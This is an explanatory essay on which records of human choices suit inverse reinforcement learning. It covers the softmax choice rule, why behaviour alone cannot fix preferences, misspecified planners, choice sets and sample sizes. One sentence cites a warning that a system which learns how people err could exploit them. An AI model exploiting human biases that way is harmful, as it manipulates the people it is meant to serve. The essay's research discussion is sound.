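# Datasets of human choices for learning human preferences: which are usable, and for what

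## What does it mean to learn preferences from recorded choices?

Preference learning means working out what people want from records of what they do, such as their moves in a game or their bids at an auction. Economists have long done this to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up because it is hard to write down everything a machine ought to aim for, and human behaviour provides evidence about it. Stuart Armstrong (2020) asked readers of two online forums on AI and rationality for such records in *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, posted on 21 April 2020. He was starting to put his ideas about deducing human preferences into practice and wanted records of more than a thousand "real humans making non-trivial decisions in not-too-complicated circumstances".

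The replies to *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?* were short and varied. Max Daniel's list included the ultimatum game (one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing), eBay bidding, chess, elections, casinos, online poker and dating sites. Ozzie Gooen pointed to websites, which log the adverts that users click and the films they pick. Another answer proposed film and product ratings from Netflix and Amazon, and a set of laboratory decisions from fewer than 300 people, too few to meet Armstrong's size condition. Ofer found two datasets of people playing Minecraft, a building game. Jan Brauner pointed out that any labelled dataset for machine learning also records choices, as in ImageNet, where a person looked at each picture and picked one of a thousand labels. Charlie Steiner thought game scores were a dull stand-in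 for human values and wanted games that involve taste, such as furnishing a house in *The Sims* or colouring in a dinosaur. Gordon Seidoh Worley recalled a 2018 contest to design a dataset of human values, which he had won by arguing that the approach would not work.

Armstrong did not explain his conditions, but there is a reason for each. With data from many people, a researcher can tell an error that most people share from one person's habit. But if a thousand people choose only once each, the researcher learns about the make-up of the population and very little about any one person. The people have to be real because a simulated player makes only the kinds of errors its programmer wrote in. Trivial decisions are nearly useless because, if everyone takes the obvious option, the record shows which option is better but not by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is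 insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also point out that existing methods are limited on tasks people do not find trivial, because people depart from rationality in regular ways.

To account for the circumstances, the researcher has to list what each person could have done and calculate where each option leads. This calculation grows very fast with the number of variables needed to describe the situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of economists' and computer scientists' methods, explains that $d$ variables with $N$ values each give $N^d$ possible states, so six variables with ten values each make a million. Steiner had the same worry about open-world games, where players can do too many different things. Decisions that are hard for the person making them also tend to be hard for the researcher to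 model.

### Alice's lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an everyday example that can illustrate all the vocabulary. Alice goes out to eat and takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe, but the path runs past a donut shop, and she ends up eating donuts.

Alice's *preference* is her ranking of the two meals by how much she wants them. A *reward function* gives each meal a number, higher for the one she wants more, say 10 for the cafe and 6 for the donuts. Her *policy* is what she does in each situation, such as walking on at one corner or going in at a particular door. Her *planner* is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns what she wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as $p(R) = \pi$, where $R$ is the reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the policy. A dataset records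 only samples of $\pi$. Her *choice set* at the door of the donut shop is everything she could have done there, including walking on and going home hungry.

Someone who values the cafe at 10 and the donuts at 6 might still eat the donuts. One well-studied explanation is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to value things less the further away they are in time, with the value falling steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose Alice divides the value of a meal $d$ steps away by $1 + d$. At home, she is three steps from the donuts and four from the cafe, so she compares $6/4 = 1.5$ with $10/5 = 2$ and sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, she is zero steps from the donuts and one from the cafe, so she compares 6 with $10/2 = 5$ and goes in.

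She will do the same tomorrow. That makes it a *systematic bias*, a departure from a person's best choice that recurs in a predictable direction. A random error, such as misreading a street sign, sends her astray one day and not the next, and over many lunches it washes out. The bias does not wash out: the more lunches a researcher records, the more firmly a simple count points to donuts. (Calling it a bias already takes the side of the Alice who left home against the Alice at the door. Nothing in her footsteps forces that verdict, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone never can.)

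The count of donuts gives Alice's *revealed preference*, the one inferred from what she did. If someone asks her over breakfast and she names the cafe, that is her *stated preference*. The stated preference isn't necessarily more accurate, because people answer questions badly too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay on learning human values by asking about them, says that people have limited knowledge and various biases, and that the effect of those biases depends on how the question is asked. A mismatch between two measurements also doesn't prove that there are two preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between options with the prices people put on them, and treats both as noisy measurements of one underlying preference. If the noise differs between the two tasks, the answers can disagree even when the preference is the same.

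### From actions back to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and the machine learns by trial and error which actions maximize it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the researcher starts with the actions, assumes a planner, and looks for the reward function that would have led that planner to produce them.

In a common version, the researcher describes every option by a few features, such as length of walk, price and amount of sugar, and guesses a weight for each. She then computes how a person with those weights would behave under the assumed planner. If the computation predicts that Alice eats more sugar than the data shows, the researcher lowers the weight on sugar, and she repeats the process until the predicted and recorded totals agree. Rawat and Rust explain that, under the usual planner, matching the totals gives the same weights as maximum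 likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing whatever makes the recorded data most probable. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

The usual planner is the *softmax choice rule*, also called Boltzmann rationality. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes it as the default model of variable choice in reinforcement learning. In the simplest form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, with slightly different symbols, it reads

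$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta r(c)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the choice set, $a$ is an option in it, and $P(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the person picks $a$. The reward $r(a)$ is the value of $a$ to the person, and $e$ is the constant 2.718…. The sum in the denominator runs over every option $c$ in the set, so that the probabilities add up to one. The consistency parameter $\beta$ sets how closely choice follows value. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches one. When a choice has later consequences, as turning onto a street does, the formula uses the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards in place of $r(a)$.

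With two options, $A$ and $B$, the rule becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

and a little rearranging turns an observed choice rate into a statement about values:

$$\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)) = \ln \frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}.$$

### What a choice rate of 73% fixes

Suppose the cafe and the donut shop are equally close, and Alice picks the cafe ($A$) over the donuts ($B$) for 73% of her lunches. Then $\beta$ times the difference in value is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

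The lunch choices determine only the product of the value difference and the consistency parameter $\beta$. A value difference of 4 with $\beta = 0.25$ gives 73%, but so do a difference of 40 with $\beta = 0.025$ (a strong preference acted on erratically) and a difference of 0.4 with $\beta = 2.5$ (a weak preference acted on consistently). Another thousand lunches of the same kind would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not separate the two factors. In statistics, the product is called *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would fix it uniquely, while its two factors are not identifiable. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* (logit is the economists' name for the softmax rule) that the consistency parameter is commonly set to 1 for this reason, but that it still exists.

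This hardly matters for ranking Alice's meals. It also doesn't affect comparisons between her own value differences, provided her consistency stays the same, because $\beta$ cancels out of the ratio. It does matter for comparing people. If her colleague Ben picks the cafe 88% of the time, his product is about 2, and he may want the cafe twice as much as she does, or he may be twice as consistent. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on fitting AI models to individual users, separates the two factors by requiring the weights on a person's different rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This gives a definite answer, but it depends on the convention that everyone cares the same amount in total. Extra measurements can help more than conventions. People decide faster when the options are further apart in value, and *Time will tell* (2018) derives a condition on response times under which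 choices identify the preferred option without any assumption about the structure of the noise.

The softmax formula can be derived from two different accounts of why Alice chose donuts for the other 27% of lunches. In the economists' derivation, as Rawat and Rust set it out, Alice always chooses what is best for her under passing influences, such as a craving or the rain, that she feels and the observer cannot see. The formula follows exactly if those influences have a particular bell-like distribution. Jeon and colleagues instead derive it for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, in which case some of the donut lunches were mistakes. Because both accounts give the same formula, fitting it to the data cannot show which is right, yet a machine meant to help Alice ought to leave her donuts alone under the first account and perhaps not under the second. And if the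 73% came from a hundred people eating once each, it might describe 73 people who firmly prefer the cafe and 27 who just as firmly prefer donuts, with nobody choosing inconsistently.

Learning from choices also requires assumptions about the choice set, the options a person is choosing among. Suppose a second donut shop, identical to the first, opens next door. Under the softmax rule, the cafe's share falls from 73% to about 58% because the formula counts the new shop as a fresh option. But Alice's tastes haven't changed, and most people would expect the two shops to split her donut lunches. The share falls because, under the rule, adding an option never changes the odds between two others. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* offers this property as a reason for building the rule into machines. It may well be one, but the property doesn't reliably describe how people choose. Jeon and colleagues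 warn that a researcher who watches someone act freely, rather than showing them two options, has to guess the choice set, and a wrong guess can spoil the inferred reward.

The rule's most serious weakness for learning what people want is that it always makes a better option more probable than a worse one. A model that uses it therefore infers that a person values most whatever she does most often, which is wrong in the earlier example of Alice and the tempting shop door. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the broader point that noise does not cover all the ways people fail to act optimally. Evans and colleagues built an alternative that keeps the softmax rule but lets the planner discount hyperbolically. Given three episodes in which an agent chose donuts twice and the cafe once, a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts, while theirs put a probability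 of 0.59 on a preference for the cafe.

That is not far above 50%, and it depends on how much random noise the researcher expects beforehand. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people, in two groups, to explain an agent's route after two earlier episodes in which the agent had gone to the cafe. The group that saw an episode like Alice's rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation, and the group that saw the agent take a longer route to the cafe rated avoiding temptation highest. So ordinary people do make this inference. It is harder to say whether they are correct, because the agent was a figure on a grid and had no lunch preferences to check against.

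### Three uses for a dataset

Researchers can use a record of choices to train a model of preferences. They assume a planner, meaning a model of how people choose given their rewards, then infer the rewards and use them to score options that nobody has chosen yet, as with the Google Maps routes. For this to work, the choices must depend on what people want, and the assumed planner must be close enough to how people actually choose. Chess records are a poor fit, however many there are, because we already know what the players are trying to do.

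A known reward is an advantage for training a model of human error, because any gap between the person's play and the best play must then come from the planner. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which researchers took the reward in professional tennis as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and used it to infer what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner on tasks with known rewards and then use it to infer the unknown rewards in other tasks. Their motivating case is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A researcher who models her as a softmax planner cannot infer that she underestimated the work.

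In their experiments, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network's approximation. This result partly reflects the network they had in 2019, and they tested simulated agents rather than people. They also raise a deeper problem, which is that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from people's chess moves might be of little use for interpreting their choice of lunch. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system that has learned how people go wrong can use that knowledge to exploit them.

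The remaining use is testing an inference method, which needs a dataset where the researcher knows people's preferences from another source and can hide them from the method. For example, she could give the method records of chess games without specifying that the players wanted to win, then check whether it infers that goal. If nobody knows the true reward, she can compare the results with stated preferences or human judgments, though both are open to doubt. Accurate prediction of the next choice is not a substitute. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

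## Why can behaviour alone not settle what people want?

Evans and colleagues describe a smoker who says he wants to quit. His smoking seems like a mistake only because we believe him. A researcher who saw only his smoking could equally conclude that he loves smoking and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same problem arises for every person and every reward function, and that more data does not solve it.

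Their proof assumes that the researcher already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, including what he would do in situations that never arise, so watching him would teach her nothing more. She also knows where each action leads. Her only task is to split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. But for any $R$, a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ satisfies this equation, so the policy rules out no reward function.

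This ambiguity is worse than the one in Alice's 73%, which left the ranking of her meals intact. It is also worse than the ambiguity with perfectly rational people, whose behaviour in one environment often fits several reward functions. A researcher can watch rational people in other environments until only one reward function is left, up to a choice of scale. Other environments do not help here, because a planner that ignores its input can output the person's actions in those too. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a practical consequence from an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, under some reward function that fits everything the machine has seen, its result falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

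### Five explanations of one blunder

Suppose a chess player moves a knight and leaves her queen where her opponent can capture it without losing a piece in return. The ordinary explanation is that she wanted to win and overlooked the capture. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit the move equally well.

A chess player who moves her knight may have no preferences. In that case, her reward is zero for everything, and her planner is a list of the move she plays in each position, including the knight move in this one.

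A chess player who loses her queen may also be perfectly rational and have wanted to make exactly the moves she made. She would then have lost the queen on purpose and not have been trying to win. In this explanation, the reward is 1 for the move she plays in each position and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the move with the highest reward.

The last of the three reverses both signs. The move she plays has a reward of −1, every other move has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the move with the lowest reward. On this reading, she would have preferred any other move and made the worst possible choice.

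Each of these accounts also predicts every other move she will ever make, so more of her games cannot count against any of them. A fifth explanation reverses the signs in the ordinary one. She wants to lose, but her planner works against her goals as skilfully as a normal player's works for them. On this account, her thousands of sound moves failed to get her what she wanted, and losing the queen was a rare move that helped.

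### Why simplicity does not help

Most people find these explanations absurd and think the ordinary one is simpler. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

The argument has two steps. First, running the planner on the reward function produces the player's policy, so no explanation of her moves can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Second, adding a few lines to that program turns it into a degenerate explanation, for example "give 1 to the move the policy plays and 0 to the rest" and "pick the highest". The degenerate explanations are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible. The explanation that the player wants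 to lose is only two minus signs longer than the explanation that she wants to win, so simplicity cannot separate those two either.

How many lines "a few" means depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every program's length by at most some constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is the single symbol 0 and all its rivals are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their result only for "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where the conversions above add no more than a small fixed length. This definition assumes most of what the proof concludes. The substantive claim is that ordinary programming languages are reasonable in this sense, which is very plausible (picking the highest of several numbers takes a loop and a comparison), but they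 argue for it without proving it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also do not prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, and they call this a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation would have to include the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also need many judgments that behaviour does not supply, since Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently, and people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one, though Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this is only suggestive.

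Even without the conjecture, simplicity could not pick out the sensible explanation. It might not favour the absurd explanations, but the sensible one could at best roughly tie with them.

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. They call them *normative assumptions*. A researcher has to supply some to infer preferences from behaviour, and the methods that infer preferences from biased behaviour can all be read as different ways of supplying them.

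### Where the working methods get their assumptions

Evans and colleagues model a person's choices using a list of possible agents. Each agent has its own values for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, strength of discounting and level of random noise. It is also either naive, failing to foresee its own temptation, or sophisticated, planning around it. The method gives each agent a prior probability and multiplies this by the probability that such an agent would have walked the observed route, so it infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. If Alice sets off on the short route to the cafe and ends up with donuts, then either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them. Someone who takes a long route to the cafe past a closed noodle shop may have been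 avoiding the donuts, or may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open.

The perverse chess player causes no trouble here because the list includes only agents that are more likely to take an action that looks better to them. But if a real person has a bias that the researcher left out, the method has to attribute the resulting behaviour to the wrong values, the wrong beliefs or extra noise. There is also fairly little evidence that the list resembles people's own assumptions. Of 50 people who judged the model's three-episode example, 54% gave the same answer as the model, that the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

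Shah and colleagues trained a neural network as the planner instead of listing biases, but they still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone does not rule out someone who consistently pursues the opposite of what she wants, so they also assumed either that the rewards are known for some tasks or that people are close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent before training it on the biased behaviour.

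Across twelve kinds of simulated agent, a machine acting on the inferred rewards earned 86% of the maximum on average when the network had started from the optimal agent, and 3% when it had not. Yet the network without this start predicted behaviour better, getting 72% of an optimal agent's moves right on new maps, against 64% for the network with it. This directly demonstrates the theorem, since the planner and the reward together fitted the behaviour well while the reward alone was nearly useless.

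Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, looked for decisions that reveal more about preferences in the first place. Their main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$, between 0 and 1, be the cost of treating a healthy patient and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat a sick one. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treating has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$, and not treating has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$. Treating is the cheaper option whenever

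$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \quad \text{that is, whenever } q \ge c.$$

The doctor's preference determines a threshold, $c$, the chance of a heart attack above which she treats a patient. If she treats patients with a 12% chance and sends home those with an 8% chance, $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If every case were clear-cut, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their $c$, and no number of records would reveal it. The number of decisions a researcher needs therefore depends on how common cases near the threshold are. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, 74 decisions are enough to locate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% probability if the patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the researcher needs ten times as many decisions.

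The method even works for some doctors who make systematic errors, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. The researcher needs more decisions and a further technical condition if she does not know which information the doctor ignores. Assuming only that the doctor's results are close to the best possible is not enough, even with unlimited data. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the researcher knows the true probabilities, that there are only two options, that the doctor minimizes expected loss, and that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. The last assumption excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die but keeps failing to kill them.

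*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that work of this kind, including that of Evans and colleagues and Laidlaw and Russell, also assumes that a person's policy is fixed over time. But people who leave long records, such as chess players, usually improve as they go.

### How much harm does a wrong planner do?

Any planner a researcher writes down will be wrong to some degree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which errors are tolerable for the standard planners. If the researcher assumes the softmax rule, she can be wrong about the consistency parameter $\beta$ and still infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, but she cannot be wrong about anything else. If she only needs to get the *best* policy right, the exact probabilities don't matter, but the real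 person must take the best action more often than any other in every situation, which Alice doesn't do at the door of the donut shop.

A researcher who assumes that people are always optimal cannot treat any choice as a mistake. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, rewards inferred under this assumption earned 87% of the maximum when the agent really was optimal, but 8.5% when the agent was noisy, with no other bias.

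Skalse and Abate also show that a small error about how far people discount the future, or about where actions lead, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is any good. The guarantee also fails if the researcher makes no such error but then uses the reward in a slightly different environment. For example, suppose the cafe serves soup or curry with equal probability, and Alice finds out which only when she arrives. A visit is worth 10 to her on average if soup is worth 12 and curry 8, and also if soup is worth 8 and curry 12, so her record of visits would be the same in both cases. Then the cook starts making curry nine days out of ten. A visit is now worth 8.4 in the first case and 11.6 in the second, and a machine that assumed the wrong case could send her to the wrong place.

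These results are about guarantees, and they leave open how often inference goes badly wrong in practice. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines the size of the error. Its negative result is that, when actions vary continuously, for any dataset and any assumed planner one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is quite contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the dataset.

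The good news needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has already led someone to choose it over vanilla, then making it more rewarding still never sends her back to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{k}\,D.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that define the true reward function, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred set, and $k$ is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. $D$ is the average difference between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, measured by KL divergence. The left-hand side is the expected squared error in the reward, so halving the error in the planner at least halves the bound on the error in the reward.

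Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A method that assumed near-perfect play therefore gave the wrong estimate of where they were trying to land, and the error shrank as the assumed planner came closer to real play. This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the assumed planner were correct, and they give a simple navigation problem in which their condition fails. The result supports work on better models of human error, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a player who crashes was trying to land or to crash.

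### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that even a correct ranking of Alice's options might not amount to her values, because it leaves out her reasons. Alice may put the vegetarian cafe above a steakhouse because she likes the soup or because she thinks it is wrong to eat animals, and a machine ordering food for her wedding should act differently in each case. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, whereas a reward function puts a number on everything. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

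I think most preference researchers would say that inferred preferences are evidence about values and need not be the final target.

Reasons often show up in behaviour if the choices are varied enough. When the cook switches to chicken stock, the Alice with moral objections stops ordering the soup, while the other Alice keeps ordering it. Negotiated standards also require evidence of what the people affected would accept, and their votes and answers are choices that need a planner to interpret. This answer does not deal with values that people cannot compare. Someone who cannot compare two options may pick each about half the time, and a softmax model will then estimate a difference near zero between them, as it would for someone who finds them equally good.

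### What this means for choosing data

No dataset removes the need for a normative assumption, but some make the assumption much easier to accept. One kind records tasks where people's goal is hardly in doubt, such as chess. If a player loses her queen, the researcher can dismiss the idea that she wanted to lose it. This is still an assumption, since a parent may lose to a child on purpose.

Observing choices in varied settings also helps. A record of Alice's lunches from before and after the cook's habits changed would show whether she prefers soup or curry. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player with a strong hand calls a bet although her opponent has been betting very confidently. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows his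 cards would show which she wants, provided that she wants the same thing in both hands and is trying to get it. Varied settings narrow down the possible rewards only if the researcher makes an assumption like this about the planner.

The researcher can also ask people what they wanted. A chess player who says "I didn't see the bishop" gives evidence that she didn't mean to lose her queen. Her answer is also behaviour, produced by a planner with its own errors, but these are often different from the errors in her moves. The smell of donuts draws Alice through the door, but she doesn't smell them when someone asks her about lunch over breakfast. If her answer and her choices agree, a single bias is therefore less likely to explain both.

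## What must a dataset record to be usable?

A dataset can meet all of Armstrong's conditions and still be useless because nobody wrote down the right things. A list of the lunches a thousand people bought is little help to a researcher who doesn't know what else was on the menu. Nine things matter most:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The full choice set | The researcher thinks people rejected options they never had |
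| What the person knew | Ignorance passes for taste |
| A persistent identifier for each person | Two people who disagree look like one person who wavers |
| Whether the choice had real consequences | People may pick what sounds good, or whatever is quickest |
| Variation in the options that the person did not cause | The model credits one feature with the effect of another |
| Repeated choices | The estimate for any one person is too rough to use |
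| A known goal or an independent report | Mistakes pass for preferences |
| Who the people are | The results describe the wrong population, or software |
| Permission to use the data | People bear risks they never agreed to |

### Options and beliefs

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging. He doesn't notice that the shop also sells a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A researcher who believes the shopper compared the two bags will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In fact, his purchase reveals nothing about how he would rank them. With only one option in the choice set, the softmax rule gives $P = e^{\beta r}/e^{\beta r} = 1$ whatever the value of $r$.

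Freedman and colleagues also simulated people finding routes across a grid with patches of lava. One simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and chose a long one that crossed lava. The machine's calculation included, among her options, a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. In the most extreme cases, a wrong choice set moved the machine's estimate towards the opposite of the true reward. But these cases were not typical. When the simulation picked choice sets at random, the median loss was zero for every kind of error, because the machine's estimate of the reward usually didn't shift enough to change what it did.

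Shops and websites can record what they offered more easily than what people noticed. For example, people click more on items at the top of a page (position bias), partly because they don't look at the rest.

A dataset must record what the person believed about the options as well as the options themselves, because those beliefs may have been wrong. *Data for IRL*, a 2022 post about the data that inverse reinforcement learning needs, describes someone who wants to reach a place as quickly as possible but takes the long way because she doesn't know about a shortcut. She planned perfectly given the routes she knew, but a method that assumes she knew about the shortcut may infer that she finds something rewarding along the longer route. A record of whether she had ever used the shortcut would help the researcher avoid this error.

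The post also gives an example of a record that stops too early, showing only part of a path, so the reward could be in any of six places. In another example, the record leaves out a feature that explains the behaviour. Someone walks to one corner to pick up a key and then to another to open a chest. If the data shows where she was but not whether she had the key, a common method infers that she values something along the way. A closely related method does much better on this example, but it doesn't solve the general problem of missing features.

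A commenter named Erik objected that the central obstacles were people's poor planning and their knowing less than the machine, and he thought other requirements on the post's list, such as accounting for the dependence of values on context, were minor. The post's author agreed about which problems were hardest. This ranking seems right for research problems, since even a perfect record of Alice's lunches would not explain why she gives in at the door of the donut shop. It is less useful for deciding what data to collect, because a researcher can improve her model of planning years later but can't find out what was on the menu if nobody recorded it.

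People's knowledge also changes with experience. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated a person learning her way around a small grid, then tested how well an algorithm could identify her reward function from 25 candidates. For an algorithm that treated her habits as already settled, the probability of the true function was barely above its initial 4%, even after 181 trips. The earliest trips were the least useful. This supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording starts.

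But early choices can be very informative if the researcher models the learning. If two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random, an experienced person has no reason to favour either button, so her presses reveal nothing about her tastes. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. For a researcher to make this inference, the dataset must record what followed each choice and how much practice the person had before it.

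### Consequences and causes

A choice is better evidence of preference when the result affects the person choosing. Someone filling in a questionnaire about lunch can pick the salad without having to eat it. Paid participants may also click through without reading if nothing depends on their answers.

To estimate how much people care about a feature, such as price, a researcher needs data in which the feature varies for reasons unrelated to what people want. Suppose a shop raises the price of umbrellas whenever it rains. Its records will show people buying more umbrellas at higher prices, and a researcher who leaves the weather out of the model will conclude that people prefer higher prices. If the shop set each day's price at random, price and rain would be unrelated over many days, and the researcher could estimate the effect of price alone.

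Sometimes people cause the variation themselves. Alice may walk past the donut shop more often on days when she already wants a donut. A researcher who compares those days with the others will overestimate how much the smell tempts her. The comparison is fairer if a closed road forces her past the shop. *Data for IRL* raises a similar difficulty with social norms. A person may follow a rule because she values it or because everyone around her expects it, and records from places with different expectations help researchers tell which.

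### How many choices does one preference take?

Suppose two options differ by an amount $x$ on one feature, and a person puts weight $w$ on that feature. With the consistency parameter set to 1, the softmax rule says that she picks the option with more of the feature with probability $P = 1/(1 + e^{-wx})$. After $n$ independent choices, the standard error of the estimated weight, which is the typical size of its error, is approximately

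$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{x\sqrt{n\,P(1-P)}}.$$

If the true weight is 1 and the options differ by 1, then $P$ is 0.73, $P(1-P)$ is about 0.197, and the standard error is about $2.26/\sqrt{n}$.

| Choices by one person | Standard error | Rough 95% range for a true weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

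Five choices do not even show whether she likes or dislikes the feature. The formula also overstates how informative such a short record is, because about one time in five she will pick the same option all five times, which makes the best-fitting weight infinite.

The size of the difference between the options also matters. If they differ by 10 instead of 1, she almost always takes the better one, and the standard error after 100 choices rises from 0.23 to about 1.5. If they differ by only 0.1, her choices are close to coin flips, and the standard error rises to about 2. So near-ties are as little use as the trivial decisions Armstrong wanted to avoid.

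This is why a thousand people are not enough by themselves. If each makes five choices, the researcher can estimate the average weight to within a few hundredths, but her estimate for any particular person is still off by about 1.

### Borrowing from other people

She can improve each person's estimate by pooling, which means starting from what she knows about everyone else. *Data for IRL* suggests this on the grounds that people share many values, such as not hurting others needlessly.

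Suppose people's weights follow a bell curve around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For someone with five choices, the best estimate is a weighted mix of her own data and the group average. Her own estimate gets a share of

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1.0^2} = 0.2,$$

and the average gets the remaining 0.8. The typical error of the mix is about 0.45, so pooling has been worth 20 extra choices.

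The gain depends on the person being like the others. If her true weight is −1, the mix averages $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.6$, and the researcher would conclude that she likes something she dislikes. With more of her choices recorded, her own data would get a larger share and correct the mistake, so pooling is riskiest for unusual people with short records.

In chess, a better starting point can greatly reduce how much data a model needs from each player. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a paper on predicting strong players' moves, compares earlier attempts to model individual players. Adapting a general model to one player took at least 5,000 of that player's games and was ineffective with about 1,000. A later method, which models each new player by starting from a set of prototype players, needs only about 20 games. These models predict moves, which are easier to check than what someone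 wants.

### What averaging destroys

Pooling does the most damage when people fall into groups with opposing preferences. For example, suppose a canteen sells soup with or without chilli. Half of its customers prefer chilli by 2 units, so they order it 88% of the time. The other half prefer soup without chilli by 2 units, so they order chilli 12% of the time. Together they order it 50% of the time, which the softmax rule converts into a value difference of $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. This wrongly implies that every customer is indifferent to chilli. If the canteen then serves only the cheaper soup, half of its customers will get the one they dislike.

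*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an anonymous 50:50 split fits at least two other explanations equally well. Every customer might waver, or nobody might have a preference but the order form forces them to pick. Collecting more anonymous orders would not show which explanation is right. In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, a rule that used only those answers did little better than chance at deciding whether to average the answers, tailor the result to each person, or ask again.

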